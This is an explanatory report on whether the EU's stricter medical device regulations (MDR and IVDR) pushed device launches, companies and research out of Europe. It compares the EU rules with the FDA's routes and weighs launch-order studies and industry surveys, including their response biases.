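# Did stricter device regulation drive medical innovation out of Europe?

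## What changed in Europe's device rules, and what would it mean for innovation to leave?

Medical devices are products other than drugs that people use to diagnose, treat or monitor patients. They include sticking plasters, contact lenses, X-ray machines, pacemakers and some software. A related category, in vitro diagnostics (IVDs), covers tests on samples such as blood or tissue, including HIV and pregnancy tests. The European device market was worth about €170 billion in 2025, second to the American market, and the industry employed more than 930,000 people in Europe, according to the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745* (2025).

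In April 2017 the European Union (EU) adopted two laws that made the rules for these products much stricter. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), has applied since May 2021, and Regulation 2017/746 on in vitro diagnostics (IVDR) has applied since May 2022. Industry groups, consultancies and the Commission, the EU's executive, have since warned that new devices reach patients elsewhere first and that companies, products and research are leaving. The episode also matters outside medicine, because opponents of AI safety rules similarly predict that if one country regulates AI strictly, developers will go to another.

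### Risk classes, the CE mark and notified bodies

From the 1990s until the new laws took effect, three directives governed devices in the EU: one for active implants such as pacemakers, one for in vitro diagnostics (IVDs) and one for nearly everything else. A directive sets a result that each member state must achieve through its own law. The new laws are regulations, which apply directly and in the same words in every member state.

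The old and new laws share a basic design, though. Both classify a device by the harm it could do, and the class determines how much outside checking it needs before sale. The examples below for the old main directive come from *The EU Medical Device Regulation and the U.S. Medical Device Industry* (Daigle and Torsekar, 2019), an article by two analysts at the US International Trade Commission.

| Class under the main directive | Examples | Who checked before sale |
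|---|---|---|
| I | Tongue depressors, urine bags | The manufacturer alone |
| I, sterile or measuring | Dressings, scalpels | A notified body, for the sterility or measurement only |
| IIa | Syringes, nebulisers | A notified body |
| IIb | Defibrillators, incubators, lung ventilators | A notified body, in more depth |
| III | Breast implants, stents | A notified body, in most depth |

A manufacturer whose product meets the requirements puts the CE mark on it and may then sell it throughout the EU. For anything above the simplest class I products, the manufacturer first needs a certificate from a notified body, which is an organisation, usually a private company, that a national authority has designated to audit manufacturers and assess their devices. Manufacturers choose their notified body and pay its fees. Under the directives, certificates had to be renewed every five years. No EU agency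 approves devices the way the European Medicines Agency assesses many new drugs.

### The American routes

In the United States, a single government agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reviews medical devices. It sorts them into three classes and offers three main routes to market, which it describes in *How to Study and Market Your Device*.

Premarket approval (PMA) is the most demanding route and applies to class III, which covers devices that sustain life, many implants, and other devices that could do serious harm. The manufacturer must supply valid scientific evidence, including clinical evidence, that the device is reasonably safe and effective for its intended use.

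Most class II devices and a few in class I go through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, called the predicate. The two must be similar enough in intended use and technology, and the FDA may ask for performance tests. Only some 510(k) applications contain clinical evidence. The FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* describes 510(k) review as comparative, whereas premarket approval (PMA) requires an independent demonstration of safety and effectiveness.

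A new device that has no predicate but poses only low or moderate risk can go through the FDA's De Novo route. The FDA decides whether general controls, alone or with controls specific to the device type, are enough to keep the device safe and effective. If the device gets through, it can serve as a predicate for later 510(k) applications, which saves companies with similar devices much of the work the first company had to do.

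### Why the EU replaced the directives

Three safety failures did most to discredit the old system. The best known involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that for several years filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade silicone its notified body had approved. French authorities recalled the implants in 2010. The European Commission says the implants harmed thousands of women worldwide, and Daigle and Torsekar report at least one confirmed death and thousands of operations to remove them.

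In the same year the manufacturer DePuy recalled hip replacements whose ball and socket were both metal and could shed metal particles into the surrounding tissue as they rubbed together. The other case was surgical mesh, a synthetic netting that surgeons implanted through the vagina to support pelvic organs that had dropped out of place. Some patients suffered lasting pain, or the mesh wore through into nearby tissue. The FDA published a safety warning about this use in July 2011. American surgeons had also implanted both devices, so neither case was a failure of European law alone.

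The PIP affair was a fraud. Breast implants were already in class III, and a clinical trial of the approved silicone would have revealed nothing about the silicone PIP actually used. An unannounced inspection, or a laboratory test of implants taken from the shelf, might have caught the company. The hip and mesh manufacturers, by contrast, sold what they had declared, but there was too little clinical data to show how the products would behave over years in the body, and later warnings spread slowly between countries. The reform therefore had to both detect fraud and improve clinical data, and much of the cost that manufacturers complain of comes from the work on clinical data.

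Another, more routine complaint was that national authorities supervised notified bodies with varying rigour, and manufacturers could apply to whichever one they liked. Daigle and Torsekar mention allegations that some companies deliberately registered devices where enforcement was weak. There was also no public database of the devices on sale, so several member states had set up their own registers, some of which were incompatible. Even so, the European Commission did not regard the old framework as fundamentally flawed, so the EU kept its private certifiers and CE mark and tightened the rules around them.

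### What the MDR and IVDR added

The largest change concerns clinical evidence. For class III devices and implants, the data should generally come from clinical investigations, which are trials of the device in patients. For class III implants, and for some class IIb devices that put medicines into the body or remove them, the notified body must usually also send its assessment of the clinical evidence to a panel of independent experts for review.

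Many products also moved to a higher class (up-classification). Surgical mesh and artificial spinal discs went from IIb to III. Much of the medical software that manufacturers used to certify themselves now needs a notified body's review, and new classification rules cover nanomaterials and products made of substances that the body absorbs. Reusable surgical instruments stayed in class I, but a notified body now checks the aspects related to cleaning and reuse. The law also covers some products with no medical purpose, such as dermal fillers and cosmetic contact lenses.

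The IVDR was a bigger change. The old directive listed the tests that needed outside assessment, and manufacturers certified most of the others themselves. The new law sorts all tests into four classes, A to D, by the harm a wrong result could do, and most tests now need assessment by a notified body. The EU has also designated reference laboratories for some of the highest-risk tests, starting in 2023.

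The reform also tightened supervision of notified bodies. They had to reapply for designation, under EU as well as national controls, and authorities now check samples of their work. The MDR's preamble gives notified bodies both the right and the duty to make unannounced factory visits and to run physical or laboratory tests on devices. This part of the reform responds most directly to the PIP scandal.

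Each device carries a unique identification code so that hospitals and authorities can trace it after sale, and a European database, Eudamed, holds information on products, certificates, trials and incidents. Manufacturers must actively gather evidence on how their devices perform in use instead of waiting for complaints. They also need a qualified person responsible for compliance and enough financial cover to compensate patients injured by a defective product.

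These requirements also apply to products that were already on the market. Certificates issued under the directives eventually expire, so a manufacturer that has sold a catheter for twenty years must either gather evidence that meets the new standard and obtain a new certificate, or stop selling it. The EU calls such products legacy devices and gave them a transition period. After several extensions, that period now ends between December 2027 and December 2029, depending on the product.

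The rules may soon loosen. In December 2025 the Commission proposed amendments that would relax classification for certain devices and end the fixed five-year recertification cycle, according to the consultant Trevino's summary in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. The European Parliament's health committee has largely kept that proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, as Redacción Médica reported in *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

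### One implant under both sets of rules

Suppose a small company in Lyon designs a new synthetic mesh for repairing hernias.

Under the directives the mesh falls into class IIb. The company tests its strength and checks that the material does not cause a harmful reaction in the body, then compiles a technical file, which must include a clinical evaluation. From 2010 the directive required a trial of any implant unless the manufacturer could justify relying on existing data. Manufacturers usually argued that the product was equivalent to one already in use, so published studies of a competitor's mesh might be enough, and the new mesh could go on sale before any patient had received it. The company picks a notified body anywhere in the EU to audit its quality system and examine its documentation. Once it has the certificate, the company applies the CE mark and starts selling, subject to some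 national requirements on registration and labels. Afterwards it reports serious incidents and undergoes periodic audits.

Under the MDR the same mesh is a class III implant. Before planning any trial, the company may ask an expert panel to review its plans for gathering evidence. It can still avoid a trial by claiming equivalence to a competitor's mesh, but only with a contract giving it full access to the competitor's technical documentation, and few competitors have a reason to sign one. (Equivalence to an earlier mesh of its own is easier to claim, which favours established manufacturers over new ones.) So the company will probably run a trial. If it runs the trial in Europe, it applies to the national authority, submits the trial to an ethics committee, reports serious adverse events as they happen and publishes a summary of the results.

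The notified body then reviews the file and normally passes its clinical assessment to the expert panel. Once the mesh is certified, the company publishes a summary of its safety and clinical performance, including how it compares with other treatments. Each patient receives information that identifies the implant and gives any warnings. The company keeps gathering data from patients and updates its safety report at least once a year. An inspector may visit at any time.

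Whether Europe or the United States regulates more strictly depends on the type of device. The FDA gives implants as a typical example of class III, but it puts ordinary hernia mesh in class II, so a mesh maker could use the 510(k) route and compare its product with a mesh already on sale. For this product, Europe now generally requires more clinical evidence than the United States. For an implant that needs premarket approval in the United States, the difference would be much smaller, and the United States might require more.

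### Four claims about innovation leaving

People who say innovation has left Europe may mean any of four things, each of which can be true without the others.

People who say innovation has left Europe may mean that launch order has changed, with companies now selling new devices elsewhere first and bringing them to Europe later or never. The best evidence would be a large set of devices showing when each got its CE mark and when the FDA allowed it onto the American market, for years both before and after the reform. The set would have to include devices that never reached Europe, since a list drawn from CE certificates leaves out the worst cases. Surveys of where companies plan to launch are easier to get but are weaker evidence. A company that wants the law loosened gains from giving a gloomy answer and is probably more likely to reply at all, a problem known as response bias.

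Withdrawal concerns products that already exist. Evidence of it would include certificates that lapse without a replacement, manufacturers' notices, and hospitals that can no longer buy what they used before. A simple count of withdrawals is of limited use, because manufacturers retire old models all the time and some losses matter more than others. A hospital can lose one of a dozen similar catheters without much trouble, but losing the only catheter small enough for a newborn is serious. The baseline is also poor, since the European Commission concedes that comparable figures on withdrawals under the directives were limited. Strictly speaking, losing an old product is not a loss of innovation, though income from old products often pays for work on new ones.

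Innovation can also leave through relocation, when a company moves its headquarters, staff, research or production to another country. Company registers, payrolls, research budgets and trial locations can provide evidence of a move, but it is hard to distinguish from growth. A Munich company that opens an office in Boston and keeps its Munich laboratory at full strength has expanded, and it would be odd to count it as a departure.

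The most serious claim is that fewer new devices get invented. Patents, first trials in humans and the number of new kinds of device that regulators anywhere authorise are all imperfect indicators of this. Unlike the effects described by the other three claims, a decline in invention need not be confined to Europe. Europe is a large enough market that a higher cost of entry lowers the expected earnings of a device from Minneapolis as well as one from Milan, and an investor might abandon either. If Europe's share of new devices fell while the world total held steady, one could say that invention had moved. If the world total fell, patients everywhere would have lost products that nobody could identify.

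The Lyon company could keep its laboratory in France and sell its first mesh in Texas. That would fit the claim that companies launch products outside Europe first, but count against the claim that they relocate. An American manufacturer could stop selling a children's catheter in Europe without moving any employees.

To attribute a change to the MDR, one has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the regulation. The European Commission judged that it could not make this comparison because it lacked consistent data. It also noted that the pandemic and supply chain disruptions had affected the industry over the same years.

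### Market-access rules and location rules

Whether strict rules give a company a reason to move depends on whether they regulate work done in a place or products sold there. A company can escape a location rule, such as a limit on a factory's emissions, by moving the work elsewhere, even if it still sells the product in the same place. A market-access rule applies to any product sold in a place, wherever it was developed, so a company can escape it only by giving up that market.

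The MDR mainly regulates access to the EU market. If the Lyon company moves to Boston, it still needs a CE mark to sell its mesh in Lyon. If it keeps no base in the EU, it must also appoint an authorised representative there, who shares legal liability for defective devices if the company has neglected its duties. Selling online from abroad doesn't avoid these rules, which also cover devices offered over the internet to people in the EU. If the company drops the CE mark, it may also lose sales in several countries outside Europe that accept the mark as proof of safety. A company that stays in Lyon but sells only to American hospitals needs the FDA's permission and no CE mark.

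American manufacturers were in the same position from the start, because being based in the United States did not exempt their exports to the EU from the MDR. Those exports were worth $21.6 billion in 2018, nearly 40 per cent of all US device exports. Daigle and Torsekar wrote their article because the new requirements applied to these companies too.

One part of the MDR does depend on where companies do their research. It sets requirements for the authorisation, ethical review and reporting of clinical investigations that take place in the EU. If the MDR gives companies a direct legal reason to move any part of their research, that part is clinical investigations. But the European Union also wanted to make it easier to accept results from trials elsewhere, provided that the trials followed international guidelines. A company can therefore test its mesh abroad and use the data to apply for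 a CE mark. Whether it gains by this depends on the rules in the country it chooses, and the United States also has approval requirements for device trials.

Companies may also have indirect reasons to relocate. A company that decides to launch in the United States first will want American surgeons in its trials, employees who know the FDA, and a sales team near its first customers, and its investors may start to question keeping the head office in Europe. A change in launch order could therefore lead to relocation, even though the company would still need a CE mark to sell in Europe after it moved.

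## Why did companies once launch in Europe first?

Before the MDR, a company with a new high-risk device usually obtained the CE mark years before FDA approval. Much of the gap arose because American requirements for such devices were stricter, and around 2010 American companies were warning that the FDA would drive innovation to Europe. If companies now launch in the United States first, they have reversed a pattern that regulation helped to create, and Europe's losses have to be measured from a starting point that was unusually favourable to it.

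### What a manufacturer had to prove

Under the directives, a manufacturer had to show that its device was safe and performed as intended. For high-risk devices, the FDA also required evidence of effectiveness, meaning that the device helped patients. Jeffrey Shuren, who then headed the FDA's device centre, told the Senate that this difference was the reason Europe approved devices faster (Shuren (2011), in *Medical Devices*).

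For a catheter that burns away small areas of heart tissue to stop an irregular heartbeat, a manufacturer in Europe might only have to show that it burned the right tissue without doing unacceptable harm. In the United States, the manufacturer would also have to show that patients' heart rhythm improved, which takes a larger trial and a longer follow-up. In *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* (Makower, Meer and Denend, 2010), American companies reported waiting nearly 14 months on average for permission to start a trial and then needing 21 months to run the main one. Meanwhile, they could sell their devices in Europe, and some did so to help pay for their American applications.

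For simpler devices, most of which need no trial on the 510(k) route, Europe had little or no advantage. Shuren cited an industry-sponsored analysis which found that 510(k) devices without clinical data reached the American market first at least as often as the European one. Such devices made up about 80 per cent of those the FDA reviewed each year.

### The size of Europe's head start

*Pre-marketing authorization of new medical devices in the European Union* (2015) started from 514 new devices that the FDA had approved and found both US and European approval dates for 201. Europe authorised 171 of these (85 per cent) first. Across all 201, the CE mark came an average of 2.6 years before FDA approval, and the gap widened by about two and a half months a year. This sample leaves out the many devices that never reached the United States. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting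 clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, examined 27 heart devices that had recently received the CE mark, and only seven also had FDA approval.

Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, avoided this problem by starting with 309 new cardiovascular, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received the European CE mark between 2005 and 2010. The FDA also approved 206 of them, and 129 of those (63 per cent) had the CE mark first. The median gap was one month for devices on the 510(k) route but 36 months for those that needed a new premarket approval, according to TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*. Orthopaedic devices were an exception, with the FDA approving them faster than Europe did, according to OrthoBuzz (2016).

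European patients did not necessarily get the full benefit of this head start, because hospitals rarely use an expensive device until an insurer or health service agrees to pay for it. Two FDA employees, Saptarshi Basu and John Hassenplug, measured the time until that decision. They concluded that Americans got innovative high-risk devices about as soon as patients in Germany, France, Italy and Britain, or sooner, as Gaffney (2012) reports in *Study: US Beats EU in Speed to Market*. One implantable pacemaker took 14 months to get reimbursement in the United States, 38 in France and 73 in Italy. The FDA had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but every comparison of approval dates does leave out the wait for reimbursement. European doctors also hardly used some devices until trial results came out, Hwang told TCTMD, citing research by the economist Matthew Grennan.

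### Safety problems after a European launch

Hwang and colleagues also examined whether earlier approval reduced safety. They ran a cohort study, which follows a defined group over time, and searched public records for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016. Europe had no public register of devices, so the team had to find the products through news releases and financial filings, according to TechNewsLit (2016).

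Of the 232 devices that Europe approved first, 62 (27 per cent) had a safety alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 (14 per cent) that the United States approved first. After adjusting for time, medical field, regulatory route and company size, the researchers estimated that the EU-first devices had 2.9 times the rate of alerts and recalls. Because only 11 US-first devices had an alert or recall, this estimate is imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 6.2, so the true difference could be modest or very large.

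The comparison has other weaknesses. The EU-first group includes 103 devices that had no American approval, so it mixes products that reached the United States late with products that might never have met the FDA's standard. Some companies may also have chosen Europe because they doubted their designs, and adjusting for company size would not capture this. The sample may miss devices that failed soon after an American launch, because their makers might never have applied for a CE mark. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm, because someone has to notice a fault and report it first.

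Later American data avoid the first of these problems. *Market of First Launch for High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* (Kadakia, Lalani and colleagues, 2024) covers only devices that received FDA premarket approval between 2013 and 2023. Of the devices launched abroad first, 32 per cent were later recalled, compared with 20 per cent of those launched first in the United States. The difference is in the same direction as before, but only 46 devices were launched first in the United States, and chance could explain it.

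Doctors often had little published evidence with which to judge the newest products. Hwang and colleagues classed 75 of the devices they studied as major innovations, for example because they introduced a new technology or treated a new group of patients. Only 37 of these had published results from their main trial. Europe's speed before the MDR came partly from asking for less evidence, which the MDR was meant to end, so that speed can't simply be treated as the right standard for judging the later rules.

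### American warnings of an exodus to Europe

In September 2009 the FDA began a review of the 510(k) route. Consumer groups thought the route let unsafe products through, while manufacturers found it slow and unpredictable. Makower and colleagues ran their survey in the summer of 2010 to inform the review. Josh Makower taught at Stanford, ran a device company and was a partner in a venture capital firm. Trade associations and investors paid for the work. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers checked the data and calculations but did not assess the method.

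Two associations distributed the survey. A device manufacturers' association sent it to 260 members, of whom 80 (31 per cent) gave telephone interviews. A venture capital association asked its members to pass it on to companies they had invested in. If all of them did, it reached about 750 companies, of which 131 (17 per cent) sent usable answers. After a few additions and the removal of duplicates, the sample was 204 companies, most of them small, with a median of 33 employees. Makower and colleagues estimated that this was a fifth of the American companies working on innovative devices. It was also about 4 per cent of all device manufacturers registered with the FDA, as Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim (2012) point out in *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, though that register includes defunct firms.

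The companies reported far longer waits in the United States than in Europe, and far longer than the FDA's own figures would suggest.

| Route in the United States | FDA's figure, filing to decision | Companies' experience with the FDA, from first contact | Companies' experience in Europe, from first contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 3 months | 31 months | 7 months |
| Premarket approval | 9 months | 54 months | 11 months |

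On average, respondents' devices became available to Americans two years later than to patients abroad. About 85 per cent of respondents called the European authorities highly or mostly predictable, compared with 22 per cent for the FDA. They estimated that bringing a device from concept to market cost an average of $31 million through the 510(k) route and $94 million through premarket approval. More than three quarters of that money went to stages linked to the FDA.

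An FDA spokesman answered that the survey "compared apples to oranges", because companies approach the FDA earlier in a device's development than they approach European certifiers (FDAnews' *FDA Slams Study That Accuses It of Stifling Device Innovation* (2010)). This is a fair objection to the table, since the 54 months could include early discussions and the trial itself, and unfinished reviews were counted up to the day of the survey. The 31-month figure rests on 15 respondents, and companies that went straight to filing a 510(k) application reported 10 months. Still, the objection reduces the gap without removing it, because a start-up has to pay its staff during a trial whether or not the FDA counts those months as review time.

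Kramer and colleagues criticized the survey more harshly, noting that its questions were not included with the report, that nobody had independently confirmed the answers, and that the sample was not random. They also reviewed two industry-funded PricewaterhouseCoopers reports, one based on interviews at 13 companies, and judged that "few legitimate conclusions" could be drawn from such surveys. Makower and colleagues had themselves acknowledged that companies with complaints might have been more likely to reply, but added that some companies had stayed silent for fear of FDA retribution.

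The survey's boldest claim was that companies were "relocating to other countries in greater numbers". Makower and colleagues supported this with comments from respondents and the example of one company, which had dismissed 19 employees in the United States, hired 12 in Europe and planned to move another 30 to 40 manufacturing jobs. They did not report how many companies had moved. Another case in their report involved a product that launched in Europe first but was still made in the United States. Marti Conger, an American with a damaged disc in her neck, travelled to England for an implant she could not get at home, although its maker was producing it 40 miles from her house.

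### How Congress and the FDA responded

The complaint found a ready audience in Congress. At a House hearing in February 2011, Makower said that investment was drying up and that companies were "moving overseas or closing their doors", as Perrone (2011) reports in *FDA device regulator faces critics from both sides*. The cardiologist Steven Nissen told the same hearing that the FDA was clearing too many devices too quickly. He cited a study in which about 70 per cent of the recalls for life-threatening faults between 2005 and 2009 involved 510(k) devices. (The FDA replied that most devices take that route anyway.)

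In May, Northwestern University researchers presented another survey, of 356 people, in which smaller companies overwhelmingly preferred to launch in Europe. Shuren objected that it covered less than a tenth of the industry and that several people could answer for one company, according to MedCity News' *FDA's Shuren says new 510(k) survey is informative but limited in scope* (2011). A year later, *Regulation and Access to Innovative Medical Technologies* (2012), a report by the consultancy BCG, argued that the lasting difference in approval times was leading companies to favour innovations suited to European markets.

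Shuren disputed that the industry was in decline. In June 2011 he told another House hearing that American companies dominated a world market of roughly $350 billion, and that devices had risen from 13th to fourth among American sectors for venture capital in ten years (Shuren (2011), in *Pathway to FDA Medical Device Approval*). Industry witnesses had pointed out in February that venture capital for devices had fallen by 37 per cent since 2007. Both figures can be true, since a sector can rise in the ranking while total venture capital shrinks, and the financial crisis had reduced investment everywhere. Neither side could separate the FDA's effect from the recession's.

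The FDA did, however, accept much of the criticism of the quality of its reviews. Shuren told the Senate in November 2011 that total review times had been rising for years and that unpredictability was the worst problem. Reviewers and managers were leaving the device centre at almost twice the rate of the FDA's drug and biologics centres, training was poor, and staff sometimes asked for unnecessary or inconsistent data. He also blamed manufacturers, since more than half of 510(k) applications had quality problems.

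The FDA would not drop its requirement that devices be proven effective. In May 2012 it published a report on 12 devices that were used on patients in the EU and found to be dangerous or ineffective before they could be approved in the United States (FDAnews' *EU-Style Device Approval Poses Patient Safety Risks, FDA Says* (2012)). Because the FDA chose these cases, they can't be used to calculate a failure rate, but they show the risks it saw in dropping the requirement.

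The FDA therefore focused its reforms on the regulatory process. In 2011 it announced 25 actions, including clearer guidance on data and training for reviewers. It issued draft guidance to streamline the De Novo route for new, lower-risk devices. It also set out when companies could begin first studies in humans earlier in a device's development. These are now called early feasibility studies, and the stated aim was to bring new technologies to the United States first. A priority scheme called the Innovation Pathway was meant to speed up important products, and Congress later created the breakthrough devices programme through the 21st Century Cures Act.

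Faster review may carry risks in the United States too. RAPS's *Priority Reviews for Class III Devices* found that 62 per cent of 29 high-risk devices given priority review between 2005 and 2015 were later recalled, compared with 30 per cent of 201 devices that went through standard review. The breakthrough programme has since replaced the priority schemes those devices used. Priority devices tend to be more novel, which may account for some of the difference.

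### After the reforms

Companies continued to launch most high-risk devices abroad first. Kadakia and colleagues found that 184 of the 230 devices in their study (80 per cent) were sold in another country before the FDA approved them. The median gap was 5.1 years among the devices whose earlier launch date they could find. But the number launched first in the United States rose from two in 2013 to 12 in 2023, and the rise in their share was statistically significant.

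Kadakia and colleagues suggest that the FDA's reforms may have contributed. Special review schemes can directly explain only part of the change, since 37 of the 46 US-first devices had no such designation. General improvements at the FDA could explain the others, but so could the MDR, which arrived during the same years and may have led companies to turn to the United States by making Europe harder to enter. The study counts all foreign countries together, so it does not show how many devices Europe in particular lost.

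The United States is still the largest device market and a major exporter to the EU, despite the exodus that Makower and others feared. Sales and exports are poor measures of start-up activity or research jobs, so a smaller loss could have gone unnoticed. We also don't know what would have happened if the FDA had ignored the complaints, because it began to change its procedures within months of the survey.

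The American episode is a reason to ask for separate evidence on launch order and relocation when assessing later warnings from Europe. The industry was largely right that high-risk devices reached the American market late, and it was justified in complaining about unpredictable reviews, but it had little evidence that companies were leaving. Europe might still fare worse if companies launched elsewhere first. An American company that sold its device in Europe first had a strong reason to enter its home market afterwards, because that market was the largest in the world, while a company that now starts in the United States has less to gain by adding Europe.

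## Do companies now launch new devices in the United States first?

More companies than before say they want American approval first, and more high-risk devices now launch first in the United States. Europe still leads for some devices, though. Most of the high-risk devices that the FDA approved up to 2023 had already gone on sale abroad, and the newest heart catheters got their CE marks before the FDA approved them. Nobody appears to have compared European and American approval dates across a broad set of devices introduced since 2021, so the best evidence on how the MDR affected launch order is still missing.

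### What executives told BCG and UCLA

The most widely repeated figure is that 89 per cent of companies would prioritise US approval in future. It comes from the study behind *Interstates and Autobahns*, a report published in March 2022 by the consultancy BCG and UCLA Biodesign, a medical technology centre at the University of California, Los Angeles. UCLA Biodesign questioned 104 senior people at 102 companies about 105 products registered between 2010 and 2021, and BCG helped to design the study and write it up. Johnson, McCaney and colleagues report the figure in *For Cutting-Edge Innovations, the US Pulls Ahead of the EU*, BCG's summary of the results.

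The summary does not give the wording of the question, and accounts of the report differ on who answered it. Johnson and colleagues attribute the 89 per cent to companies in general. PlasticsToday's *Gone Are the Days of Europe-First Medical Device Innovation* (2022) and BONEZONE's *Study Finds Tougher EU Regulations Force Companies to Eye U.S. Market* (2022) attribute it only to companies that had already launched in Europe. Nearly half the products had launched there, so on that reading the figure represents about 45 companies instead of about 90, although those 45 would have known both systems first-hand.

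Nearly all of the companies were American, with 90 headquartered in the United States and nine in the EU, according to Medical Design Sourcing's *Has the CE mark lost its appeal for novel medical device developers?*. To qualify, a product also needed FDA clearance, approval or breakthrough designation. This excluded companies that sold only in Europe and those that had applied to the FDA and failed. Kwame Ulmer, who co-wrote the report, accepted the criticism in an interview for Medtech Insight's *Device Makers Are Bucking Decades-Long Trend Of Launching Products In EU*, saying it "could be a limitation of the study, for sure."

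Ulmer also had a reasonable defence, which was that American companies used to launch in Europe first even though the United States was their home market, so it would be a real change if they now start at home. The companies that Makower and colleagues surveyed in 2010 were American too, and they complained bitterly about the FDA. But some were still waiting for an FDA decision, whereas nearly all the companies in the 2022 survey had obtained one. People who have succeeded with a regulator tend to think better of it, so some of the swing between the two surveys may come from the change in who answered.

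"Prioritise" is also vague. It could mean applying to the FDA first, selling in the United States first, or putting more money and staff into the American application while also pursuing a European one. When the survey asked directly about Europe, the answers were more evenly split, with 53 per cent saying they were making the CE mark a lower priority relative to FDA approval, according to BONEZONE. Among companies that already had a CE mark for their product, 23 per cent said they would in future seek registration in Japan and China before Europe.

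The respondents cannot have had much experience of the MDR when they answered, because it had applied for less than a year when the report came out. Almost all the European approvals in the sample must have come under the directives. European review had been quick, averaging 3.2 months compared with 3.9 months for FDA clearance through the 510(k) route. According to PlasticsToday, the authors cautioned that their data did not fully reflect the MDR. So the survey recorded what executives expected from a law that most of them had not yet dealt with.

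Only 22 per cent of respondents called the European route predictable for ordinary devices, compared with 62 per cent for the American one. Small companies were the most critical. MedCity News reported that some executives at multinationals suggested the MDR might raise the average quality of devices in Europe by keeping out underfunded newcomers, which would also benefit the multinationals. The report also cited Brexit and pressure on prices as reasons Europe had become less attractive, so it did not attribute the change to the MDR alone.

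These answers cannot be used to calculate an approval rate, because the survey covered only products that the FDA had already allowed onto the market or singled out as promising. Later writers have still sometimes treated them as a record of approvals. *Recent regulatory developments in EU Medical Device Regulation*, a review article on biomaterials, calls the survey an analysis of market approvals and concludes that the United States has overtaken the EU in "successful approval rates".

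The FDA found that almost two thirds of manufacturers of novel devices intended to bring them to the United States first or at the same time as to other major markets, according to MedTech Dive. The agency had aimed to make the United States the priority market for such devices. Because the figure includes companies planning simultaneous launches, it does not show how many intended to launch in the United States first.

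### What manufacturers told MedTech Europe

A later survey reached many more companies that sell in Europe. MedTech Europe, the industry's European trade association, ran it from 5 April to 3 May 2024, nearly three years after the MDR began to apply. The respondents were 138 manufacturers of devices and 73 of in vitro diagnostics (IVDs), based inside or outside Europe. Companies had to name their "preferred geography for the first regulatory approval", once for the period under the directives and once for the period since. MedTech Europe's *IVDR & MDR Survey Results 2024* (2024) describes this question but does not print it in full.

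According to the summary, the choice of the EU for first launch "has dropped by" 33 per cent among large device makers and 19 per cent among small and medium-sized ones. Press reports such as *New report reveals ongoing industry challenges around EU's IVDR and MDR compliance* (Law, 2025) repeated the figures as percentages. The full results show that these are falls in percentage points, so the relative falls, calculated here from the same results, are larger.

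| Manufacturers | Number | Preferred the EU first, before | Preferred the EU first, after | Fall in percentage points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devices, large | 64 | 72% | 39% | 33 | 46% |
| Devices, small and medium | 74 | 77% | 58% | 19 | 25% |
| IVDs, large | 33 | 85% | 45% | 40 | 47% |
| IVDs, small and medium | 40 | 92% | 80% | 12 | 13% |

Nearly half of the large manufacturers that once preferred to start in Europe no longer do. These groups are small, however. If every company answered the question, the number preferring to start in Europe fell by 13 among large IVD makers and by about five among smaller ones.

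Large device makers are the only group that now puts the United States ahead of the EU, by 44 per cent to 39, which works out to 28 companies against 25. This is a narrow lead and not a majority, although MedTech Europe describes it as one, because the remaining companies gave other answers. Every other group still prefers the EU. These results are far from the 89 per cent in the BCG and UCLA survey, probably largely because the two surveys had different respondents.

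Smaller companies may have stayed because they had no alternative. MedTech Europe suggests that many of them would struggle to sell overseas, whereas multinationals already have American staff and customers. A small company could therefore dislike the MDR more than a large one does and still apply for its CE mark first.

The CE mark also has value outside Europe. More than 100 jurisdictions accept it in whole or in part, so a company that obtains it first also gets a head start in many smaller markets. That advantage may shrink, because Switzerland, Brazil, Britain and Australia have been reviewing whether to accept approvals from other jurisdictions such as the United States.

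Delay is the most obvious reason for the change in preferences. Respondents reported that a notified body took 21.8 months on average to assess a device's technical documentation under the MDR. The review itself took about 11 of those months, and preliminaries and issuing the certificate took the rest. The review alone was therefore more than three times as long as the 3.2 months that companies in the BCG and UCLA survey had reported under the directives. This ratio is rough because the two surveys covered different products and may have measured from different starting points, but a difference of that size could easily change where a company applies first.

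Among the same respondents, 48 per cent of large device makers and 54 per cent of smaller ones reported fewer projects to create new devices, while only 19 and 13 per cent reported more. Yet more companies had raised their research budgets than had cut them. MedTech Europe thinks that compliance is probably using resources that would otherwise go into research. If companies book the cost of new clinical data on old products as research, that would explain why budgets rose while new projects declined. The number of launches in Europe could then fall either because companies go elsewhere first or because they have fewer new devices to launch.

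### How far the answers can be trusted

Response bias can distort a survey even if every answer is honest. Suppose that 1,000 companies sell devices in Europe and that 300 of them have decided to launch elsewhere first. A trade association sends all 1,000 a questionnaire about the MDR. The 300 are annoyed with the law, and a fifth of them reply, compared with a tenth of the other 700. The association therefore receives 60 replies from the first group and 70 from the second, and reports that 46 per cent of companies have decided to launch elsewhere first, when the true share is 30 per cent. Surveying more companies would not correct the error if the two groups still replied at these different rates.

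Respondents may also slant their answers in the hope of a looser law. Trade associations run these surveys partly to support their case, and MedTech Europe's report follows its findings directly with the reforms the association wants. The organisations behind BVMed's *Industry survey on the impact of the MDR and IVDR* (2025), a later German-led survey that also asked about research, have published proposals for changing the rules too.

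The MedTech Europe survey covered enough of the market to limit somewhat how far this could distort its result. The association estimates that respondents accounted for 35 to 40 per cent of the European device market by revenue and 50 to 70 per cent of the IVD market. Large companies make up most of that share, so the survey is closer to a full count of them than to a sample. The results for small companies could be much less accurate, because only 74 device makers out of thousands responded.

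The survey may also be biased in the opposite direction, because it could miss the companies that the MDR affected most. Almost all the device makers that responded (93 per cent) had already moved at least part of their range to the MDR. Companies that had given up on Europe, or never entered it, had little reason to fill in a long questionnaire about notified bodies.

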